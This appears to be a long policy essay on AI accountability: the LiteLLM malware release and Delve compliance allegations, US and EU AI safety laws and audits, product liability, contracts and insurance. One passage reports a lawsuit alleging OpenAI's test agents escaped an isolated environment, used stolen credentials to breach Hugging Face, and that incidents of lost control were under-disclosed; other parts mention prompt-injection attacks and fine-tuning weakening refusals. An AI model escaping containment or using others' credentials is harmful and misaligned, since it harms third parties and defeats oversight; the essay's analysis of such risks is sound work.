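LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. According to TierZero, a software vendor, LiteLLM's website displayed a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. On 24 March 2026, attackers released versions of LiteLLM that contained malware for stealing passwords and keys. TierZero writes that these versions were available for three hours, while Hinton, drawing on Black Kite's report, gives 40 minutes.

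The compromised version of LiteLLM was available long enough to do damage. Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, installed it and later reported a breach. Mercor's customers had not chosen LiteLLM, and some may never have heard of it.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on how certain controls worked during a past period. Neither it nor an ISO 27001 certificate guarantees that no attack will succeed, so TierZero overstates what they promise when it argues that they were supposed to prevent exactly this. *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026), a TechCrunch article, explains that these certifications should show that a company has strong policies for limiting incidents like this. SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on the outside software a company uses, but malware can still get through, so a breach alone is weak evidence that an audit was bad.

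Another reason to doubt these certificates was that LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, a startup that uses AI to collect audit evidence and prepare the reports. Inc. reports that Delve raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation in July 2025 and claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver, an anonymous author whose employer was a Delve client, accuses the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver alleges that the company produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and used audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The author also alleges that clients were told they were fully compliant when Delve had skipped major requirements.

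Delve has denied the allegations, according to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM*. It had also denied an earlier claim that clients' audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Delve's chief executive called the source of the accusations a hacker rather than a whistleblower. WeMoral, an opinionated website that sides with the accuser, also reports that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither event establishes that the accusations are true.

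The most concrete claim is that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. How much this proves depends on which parts matched. Audit reports contain much standard text, and a company that drafts hundreds of them will naturally reuse it. Identical tests and results would be much more serious, because hundreds of different companies could hardly have produced the same evidence.

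If Delve did write the auditors' conclusions, the reports were not third-party audits in the ISO/IEC sense, because a firm working for the audited company decided the outcome. Even so, an honest audit might not have stopped the malware. An auditor might have found weak protection around LiteLLM's release process and got it fixed, or might have tested a sample of controls that all worked.

A hospital can check a builder's SOC 2 report with a modest version of Gujarat's repeat readings. It can confirm with the audit firm that the report is genuine, look up the firm's licence, and ask the builder for the evidence behind two or three controls that it picks from the report. For instance, the builder of the notes software might have to show when it closed a former employee's account. These checks take a few hours and work best if the builder can't predict which controls the hospital will pick.

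## Laws that require safety work before release

The company in the notes example buys a SOC 2 report because hospitals ask for it, and no law requires it to. Legislators have so far focused on model providers, and in Europe the builder's main duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers the largest providers. The European Union's AI Act covers both providers and builders, but a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk products. Colorado replaced its broad law on high-risk AI with a narrower one before the original took effect.

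The AI Act calls both firms "providers" because each puts something on the market. In the table and below, "builder" still means the firm that makes the application.

| Who must act | Law | What the firm must do | Must an outsider check? | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model and inform builders; for the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks | No, but a voluntary code calls for it | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
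| Provider | California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | January 2026 |
| Provider | New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus disclosures filed with the state | No | January 2027 |
| Provider | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Much the same as New York | Yes, every year | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Builder | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, document the product, make it suitably accurate and secure | Only for some products | December 2027 or August 2028 |
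| Builder and deployer | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Give notice, keep records, allow human review of important decisions | No | January 2027 |
| Both together | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Agree in writing what information and access the provider will supply | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### State laws on the largest providers

The three state laws share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The laws cover frontier models, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York originally identified these developers by computing power. It then adopted California's revenue threshold and cut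 its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

The laws mainly cover catastrophes. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This definition would not cover a model that puts a false diagnosis into thousands of separate patient records.

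From January 2027, a provider in Illinois must publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model. A large provider must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent, if any, to which outside evaluators were involved.

From January 2028, a large provider must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complied. Because the audit is yearly, a model may be on sale for months before the auditor examines how the company handled it.

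The company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its promises and whether its internal controls work. A company that promises more has more ways to break the law, because it can be fined for violating its own framework. It may therefore promise less, although it must publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

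These audits resemble Gujarat's old system more than the one that worked. The provider chooses and pays the auditor. The payment cannot depend on the results, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must get unredacted versions of everything the provider publishes under the Act. But no outside party assigns the auditor or repeats its tests, and the same auditor can return every year, while even Gujarat's old rules stopped this after three years. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the provider consulting services.

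Illinois already requires each large provider to pay a share of what it costs the state's emergency management agency to administer the Act. The legislature could have improved the audit arrangement by paying the auditors from the same fund and letting the agency choose them, which is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the provider must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider entitled to see all the evidence, so neither the state nor the public could fully check its conclusion. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic had the same difficulty.

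The maximum fine under the Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. If a thorough audit cost, say, $2 million, skipping it and paying the maximum fine for a first violation would be cheaper. A large provider probably worries more about its reputation than about the fine.

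The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. That seems to overlook New York City's law on hiring tools, which also requires independent audits, although those cover how employers use AI rather than how providers develop it.

### What Europe requires of providers

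The AI Act applies to firms that sell models or AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give builders enough information to understand their capabilities and limits. Open-source models are largely exempt unless they are among the most capable.

Providers of the most capable models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The postponement did not affect these duties, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's AI Office was still due to take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

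The Act does not require these providers to hire an outside evaluator. Providers that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice commit to independent outside evaluation of their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already found safe enough or the provider searched properly but found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could be important while so few people can do the work. The code also has limited legal force, because under the EU's July amendment, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

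### What Europe will require of builders

The builder's duties depend on whether its product is high-risk. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late.

The notes software falls into the second group if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If it is only an administrative tool, the high-risk rules probably will not apply, regardless of how much harm a wrong note could do.

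High-risk products do not always need an outside assessment. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may require one. For products covered by other safety laws, the requirement depends on those laws. Some let a builder assess its own product if it applies official standards, and the builder can still do so if the standards or specifications it applies also cover all the AI requirements. A builder that needs an outside assessor generally chooses and pays for one itself.

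Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Those audits will be an initial reference for assessing AI built into these services.

Small builders can submit simplified technical documents, which outside assessors must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. This reduces the fixed cost of paperwork, but the amendment still requires small builders to provide the same level of protection.

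Another part of the amendment could discourage safety improvements. If at least one unit of a high-risk product is lawfully on the market before the rules start, the builder can keep selling that type of product without complying until it makes a significant change to the design. Suppose a builder launches a hiring tool in mid-2027 and a much safer model becomes available in 2029. If switching models counts as a significant change, the builder would have to comply with the full set of rules if it switched. Products intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

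### When responsibility moves along the chain

The amended Act requires the builder of a high-risk product and its model provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Failure to do so can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. This gives a small builder some leverage over a large provider, but only to obtain that help, and the provider does not have to make the model safer.

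The duty also covers general-purpose models released under open-source licences. It is hard to see how this will work, since the provider of an open model may not know who has downloaded it.

A firm can also take over another firm's legal responsibilities. If a hospital adapts a general-purpose assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the assistant becomes a high-risk system and the hospital becomes responsible for it under the Act. The original supplier then has to share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the hospital access for testing. But the supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use is enough. The rule about written agreements has no such exception, although a provider could refuse to sell to builders of high-risk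 products.

Fine-tuning can make a builder a model provider as well. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, far more than a company would use to adapt a model to clinical notes. Yet Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning, which takes a tiny fraction of that, often weakened a model's refusals. The amount of computing a builder uses is therefore a poor guide to how much it has damaged the provider's safeguards.

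Illinois adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for original training, so a builder that fine-tunes a frontier model may itself become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish the basic report, but would not need an audit if its revenue were below the threshold.

Supervision in Europe also depends on whether the same corporate group made both the model and the product. If it did, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. If separate companies made them, the Commission supervises the model, and national authorities generally supervise the product. Separate companies are also the most likely to leave safety work to each other, so the Commission and national authorities would need to share information.

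### Colorado's retreat and the federal proposals

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado's new AI law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the state's 2024 law would have imposed. The new law also drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It mainly requires transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review for automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

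In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order itself did not repeal any state law, and Illinois passed its audit requirement five months later.

Several proposals in Congress would combine federal duties with limits on the states:

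- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft under which large developers would hire federally licensed organisations to audit them. It would also stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says it would bar new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It would also allow emergency federal orders against a dangerous model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.
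- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Virginia has taken a smaller step and ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations would work.

The wording of a federal ban on state laws would affect who does safety work. A ban on state laws about model development would leave states free to regulate uses, so most new state rules would fall on builders and deployers. Providers might then have less reason to invest in safety, depending on how strict their federal duties were. The Illinois Act lets a provider comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits. A federal law that overrode the Act would not have to require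 them.

### Are any of these laws weak floors for builders?

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule lowers safety when it binds only the builder and sets a minimum for the finished product slightly below what the firms would have achieved anyway. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate the provider instead, and a duty on the provider alone cannot lower safety in that model. These laws may still achieve little, because each provider decides most of what its own framework requires.

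Colorado's law applies to AI builders, but it requires specific tasks, such as notifying a consumer or keeping a record, that a firm must do however good or bad the model is. A provider that cut its own safety work could not count on these tasks to make up for it.

Europe's high-risk rules come closest to requiring safety work before release. They require the finished product to be suitably accurate and secure, which is easier to achieve if the model's provider has done good work. For models below the top group, the provider mostly has to supply documentation and information. A builder that uses one of these models must bring its product up to standard even if the provider did very little.

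Products built on the most capable models may have the same problem with everyday errors. The providers of these models have to reduce large-scale risks, but a provider could do that well and still sell a model that often invents diagnoses. The written agreements may help, because a builder that learns about a model's faults can choose another model.

The legal text cannot show whether the European standard is weak. That depends on how safe these products would be without the rules, which nobody has measured. Suppose the standard came to mean that no more than 2 medical notes in 1,000 may contain an invented diagnosis. If the rate would have been 1.9 per 1,000 without the rule, the standard would be weak, and a provider might reduce its safety work until the rate rose to 2. If the rate would have been 8, the standard would remove three quarters of the errors.

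The text also does not show how the provider earns money. Tsoy's model suggests that a standard that binds only the builder does no such damage if the provider can charge more for a safer AI model. Two builders under the same law could therefore have providers with quite different incentives.

### How to measure the effect of a law

A comparison of products before and after a rule could easily miss that the rule backfired, because a product might stay as safe while the provider cut its safety work and the builder paid to replace it. Researchers would need to test the model separately, for example by running the same hidden-instruction attacks on each new model and on several products that use it. They would also need to add new attacks over time, because providers can learn to block the old ones.

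Illinois requires reports starting in 2027 and audits starting in 2028, so safety could be compared before and after each date. But only a few companies are large enough to need audits, and the requirement will start for most of them on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given outside evaluators access before it began. If their models became safer in 2028, it would be hard to tell how much the law contributed.

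Europe's high-risk rules will cover many more companies. Researchers could compare products launched shortly before and after December 2027, which should be fairly similar in other ways. But builders can rush a product to market to avoid the rules, and those that do may be less careful than the rest, which would skew the comparison.

A regulator that planned to require audits of builders could avoid this problem as the Gujarat researchers did, by starting with a random half of the builders. It could add the rest a year or two later, and would learn whether the audits worked before every builder had paid for one.

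### Regulating uses or regulating models

One reason to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves is that harm depends heavily on what people do with a model. The same model can suggest a recipe and summarise a cancer referral, but only a mistake in the summary is likely to injure a patient. A medical regulator also knows much more about clinical records than an office that specialises in AI models does. A rule based on computing power can also miss a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

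Supporters of regulating models reply that regulating each use instead makes every builder, including the smallest, deal separately with the same weakness inherited from the model. They argue that a rule for model providers applies to a few rich companies, and that one repair to a model can protect every product that uses it.

Some dangers also arise before a model is released. A thief can steal its weights, or it can cause harm while its developer is using it internally. Illinois therefore requires large providers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they have assessed from internal use. A law on hiring or medical software would not cover these dangers.

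However, rules for models also leave some risks uncovered, because the model's provider does not decide whether the notes software can send referrals without a doctor's approval. Alhindi stopped most attacks by restricting the agent's tools without changing the model, which no rule for the provider would have achieved.

The disagreement over whether to regulate models or their uses is partly about which harms matter most. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons will want to regulate a few model providers, while someone mainly worried about unfair hiring will start with employers and the software they buy. Where both the provider and the company building the product can affect the same harm, it is better to make each responsible for the weaknesses it can remove. A use-based law could require the builder to restrict the product's permissions and test it on clinical data, while a model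 law could require the provider to fix weaknesses that every product inherits from the model. The provider would then have less opportunity to leave its work to the builder.

### Do mandatory audits add cost without finding more?

The audit requirement in Illinois was contentious among some industry groups, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. The argument against such requirements is that they add cost without detecting more problems. An auditor who checks compliance may notice a missing document but overlook a broken safeguard. Few people are qualified to test frontier models, and yearly paperwork leaves them less time to look for serious flaws.

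The cost part of this argument is weak for the largest providers, because a $2 million audit would be at most 0.4 percent of revenue for any company over the Illinois threshold. That part is much stronger for builders, because extending annual audits to all of them could leave small ones with little money to fix faults.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Gujarat's old compulsory audits support the critics, but its reformed ones show that compulsory audits can work. Illinois has adopted few of the features that made the reformed audits effective.

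Outsiders can also find problems that a well-funded company has missed, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's systems. However, the Illinois Act does not expressly require the auditor to attempt such attacks.

All three states rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Even a modest compliance audit can check those statements against the company's records, which publication alone cannot do. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can hardly enforce that if nobody makes this comparison. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois Act as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

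Not all AI companies oppose the state laws. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed using the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. That endorsement may not extend to the audits, which only Illinois requires.

In response to the objection, a legislature could keep the audit but require the auditor to attack a sample of safeguards as well as read the documents. It could also require a second team to repeat some of the tests. If testing made up half the cost of a $2 million audit, repeating a fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, would add about $200,000.

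## Who pays after harm under liability law, contracts and insurance

A company can do all the safety work the law requires and still sell software that injures a patient. Liability law then determines which firms the patient can claim from. Contracts may shift part of the cost from one firm to another, and an insurer may pay some of it.

### The patient's claim in Europe

Suppose the notes software at an Irish hospital records a diagnosis that nobody made, and the wrong treatment injures a patient. If the builder put the software on the market after 8 December 2026, the patient can claim under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Older products stay under the 1985 directive that the revised one replaces. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a large enough update probably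 brings an older product under the new rules.

An injured patient has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

This test is hard to apply to software that is usually right. If one note in 5,000 contains an invented diagnosis, the patient can argue that nobody expects a medical record to contain one. The builder can reply that everyone knows language models, like tired doctors, make mistakes. No court has yet applied the new rules, so it is unclear how much error the public has to expect. An audit that measured the error rate would be useful evidence for one side or the other.

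Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, but the recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) exclude information. Some builder will probably argue that a false note is only information, though that seems a weak defence when the software's whole job is to write the note.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination. If a hidden instruction made the software leak the patient's record, the patient would have to claim under another law, such as the EU's data protection rules. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a hospital that spent $300,000 correcting its records would have to rely on its contract with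 the builder.

The builder is liable for the whole product, including the model inside it. A company that puts its own name on someone else's software counts as a manufacturer, and so does a hospital that develops software for its own use. Other hospitals may still be liable under national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

Several defences don't protect the builder against the patient's claim. A warning that doctors must check every note does not make a defective product safe. If the doctor failed to check, or an attacker exploited a weakness, the builder still owes the patient the full amount. A contract can't limit what the patient recovers either. The builder can ask for a reduction if the patient was partly at fault, but patients rarely have any control over hospital software.

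### What the patient can claim from the model provider

The patient can also claim from the maker of a defective component if the component made the product defective and the builder chose or agreed to include it. The definition of a component covers intangible items and connected digital services, so a model that the builder reaches over the internet seems to fit. But the text never mentions model providers. Its recitals list "AI system providers" as manufacturers, and in EU law an AI system is the finished application rather than the model. A court will probably have to decide whether a general-purpose model is a component.

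If it is, the provider has a defence that the builder lacks. It can try to prove that the fault lay in the design of the builder's product, or in instructions the builder gave the provider. If the builder let the software send referrals without a doctor's approval, the provider could argue that the model's mistake was harmless until the builder connected the model to the referral system. The defence is much weaker for an invented diagnosis in a plain summary, since summarising text is an ordinary use of the model.

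A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a provider can't use this defence just because it never read the research on hidden instructions. Publishing audit results would add to that knowledge and narrow the defence for every provider. Member states may abolish the defence, at least for some kinds of product.

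Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but this exception does not apply to software they still control. If a provider's update makes its hosted model worse at medical terms, the provider could therefore be liable for the new version, and so could the builder that passed it on. A manufacturer could also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.

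If the model has open weights, the patient may be able to claim only from the builder. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a builder that puts such software in a commercial product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a large company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. A builder that substantially modifies a model outside the provider's control, perhaps by fine-tuning it, also becomes a manufacturer of the modified version. It can avoid liability for parts that the modification did not affect, but would find it difficult to show which parts of a fine-tuned model were unaffected.

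If both firms are liable, the patient can demand the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

### How a patient can prove the claim

A patient has little chance of explaining why a language model invented a diagnosis. The Directive therefore lets a court order a firm to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the firm refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for instance by failing to keep a legally required log. Europe's rules for high-risk AI could help patients win compensation as well as prevent harm.

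If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The firm can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

Audits could help either side in such a case. A careful report might help a builder show that its software was working properly. But a court could also order the builder to hand over a report that had described the fault before the injury, subject to protections for trade secrets. A builder that fears this might prefer not to commission a thorough audit. Skipping the audit would still be risky, because strict liability makes the builder pay for the defect whether or not it knew.

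None of this helps a patient who never suspects the software. Patients have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and the responsible firm. The right to sue usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. However, a fine under the AI Act does not compensate the person who was harmed.

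### American cases

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and courts are deciding liability case by case. The most relevant case for model providers so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for talking with invented characters.

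In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claim against Google. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* (2025), Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and given its developer access to essential infrastructure. The judge held that Google could be liable as a component maker if it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

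The ruling gives limited support for suing providers. At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google's ties to the app were also unusually close. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes how Character.AI began inside Google, which later licensed its technology, hired key engineers and supplied cloud services. A provider that only sells access to thousands of builders participates much less in any one product. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the parties then agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on whether Google was liable.

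*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two other cases, which concern firms further down the value chain. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so the airline, as the deployer, was liable for the wrong information the chatbot gave a passenger. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in July 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated, but the ruling suggests that a builder can't always leave the responsibility to its customer.

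Many of the recent cases involve OpenAI, which makes both the model and ChatGPT. A woman suing over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These cases may establish what an AI company owes to the public, but they can't show how a court would divide a loss between a model provider and an independent builder, because OpenAI did both jobs.

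### California's case against OpenAI

The same is true of *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

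According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, and calls its practices a public nuisance. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. As of early December, the court had not ruled on the claims.

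The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices. It also wants the surrender of profits, repayment of money that people lost, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. As an illustration, if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count very differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The order and the loss of profits could matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

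Bonta's office also presents the case as one about costs, arguing in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in these tests and had no chance to negotiate over the risk. A suit by the state can stop a dangerous practice even if each victim has lost too little to sue. But victims receive only the repayment the court orders, and penalties go to public funds.

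### What contracts change

A builder's contract with its provider decides much of what happens after the patient has been paid. Several kinds of clause matter here.

- A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as its documentation describes. A provider that sells a model "as is" promises very little.
- An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims. By early 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all offered business customers some protection against copyright claims. An indemnity limited to copyright does nothing for a builder whose software injures a patient.
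- A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. One year's fees is a familiar cap in software contracts. The parties can exempt some claims from it, so a builder has to check whether an indemnity counts towards the cap.
- A contract can also place duties on the builder, such as testing the product or having a professional check its output. If the builder breaks them, it may lose its protection or owe the provider money.

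Builders can shift losses to their customers in the same way. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Product Liability Directive would not change this, because it covers injuries to people, not financial losses.

The Directive prevents a contract from limiting the patient's claim, but it leaves most questions about recovery between firms to national law. The one express exception is that a builder can't recover from a small software supplier if the builder agreed to give up that right. This was meant to protect innovative small firms whose software goes into a larger company's product. In AI, however, a small builder often depends on a very large provider. The exception doesn't cover such a provider, but the Directive doesn't clearly forbid the provider from capping what the builder can recover, so whether a cap is valid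 may depend on the member state.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between compensating for a harm, stopping it and correcting it. A builder can collect the full amount the cap allows while the model keeps making the same mistake. A clause that requires the provider to fix serious faults within a set time might be worth more to the builder than a higher cap.

### Who bears a $2 million loss

Suppose a builder pays $200,000 a year for access to a model, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. A fault that both firms helped cause leads to $2 million in losses, and a court would hold each responsible for half. The cap is valid between the firms, nobody has insurance, and there are no legal costs.

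| Situation | Provider bears | Builder bears | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can claim only from the builder | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $0 |
| Patients claim from the provider, which recovers half from the builder | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Patients claim from the provider, and the builder has agreed to indemnify it | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Patients can claim only from the builder, which has $500,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1,300,000 |
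| Patients can claim from both firms, and the builder has $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| The hospital loses the money, and its contract caps the builder's liability at $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,900,000 |

In the first case, the builder pays the patients $2 million and asks the provider for its half, $1 million. The cap limits the provider's payment to $200,000, so the builder bears 90 percent of the loss even though it was half responsible.

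Patients can correct this by suing the provider directly. If they sue the builder instead, and the cap applies to what the builder can recover, the result is the same as in the first case. Two builders with identical contracts and faults could therefore have losses that differ by $800,000 because their patients' lawyers chose different defendants.

The direct claim matters most to the patients when the builder has little money. A builder with $500,000 runs out, and even if the provider's $200,000 reaches the patients, they are still $1.3 million short. If they can also claim from the provider, they recover everything. An indemnity from the builder would not help the provider much here, because the builder has no money left to pay it.

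In the last case, nobody is injured and the Directive doesn't apply. The hospital recovers $100,000 from the builder, which gets half of that back from the provider. The hospital did nothing to cause the loss but bears 95 percent of it.

How the loss is divided also affects how much the provider will spend to prevent it. Suppose the failure has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and the provider could halve that chance for $40,000. This would reduce the average loss by $100,000 a year. Under the first division, the provider would save only $10,000 of that, so it has no financial reason to do the work. Under the second, it would save $50,000, which is more than the work costs.

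The provider might still make the repair despite the cap, for two reasons. First, the repair would save the builder $90,000, so the builder could offer to pay for it, if it knows about the weakness and can negotiate its contract terms. Second, the provider may sell the same model to many builders. If five of them face the same risk under the same terms, the repair saves the provider $50,000 in total, which gives it reason to pay for the work itself. A cap therefore weakens the provider's incentive most for faults that affect only a few customers, such as errors in a rare medical specialty.

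### What insurance adds

Insurance could protect the builder from bankruptcy and make sure the patients are paid. NHS England warns that a hospital may have to meet a claim if its supplier lacks enough cover, which shows why customers ask about insurance. But the policy has to cover the harm, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A builder whose insurer adopts one may need a specialist policy as well as its ordinary business insurance.

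Insurance can also weaken the builder's reason to prevent harm. Suppose the builder in the table's first case buys a policy that pays up to $1 million, leaving it to pay $800,000 of the loss. An audit and the resulting repairs would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance of failure from 10 to 5 percent.

| Builder's insurance | Average yearly saving from the audit and repairs | Worth $60,000? |
|---|---|---|
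| None | $90,000 | Yes |
| Same premium with or without the audit | $40,000 | No |
| Premium falls by the insurer's full saving | $90,000 | Yes |

Insurance removes a builder's reason to buy an audit unless the insurer rewards audits. Some specialist insurers examine an AI model before covering it, including Munich Re, a large reinsurer that has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The startup behind the AIUC-1 standard also wants to link insurance to audits.

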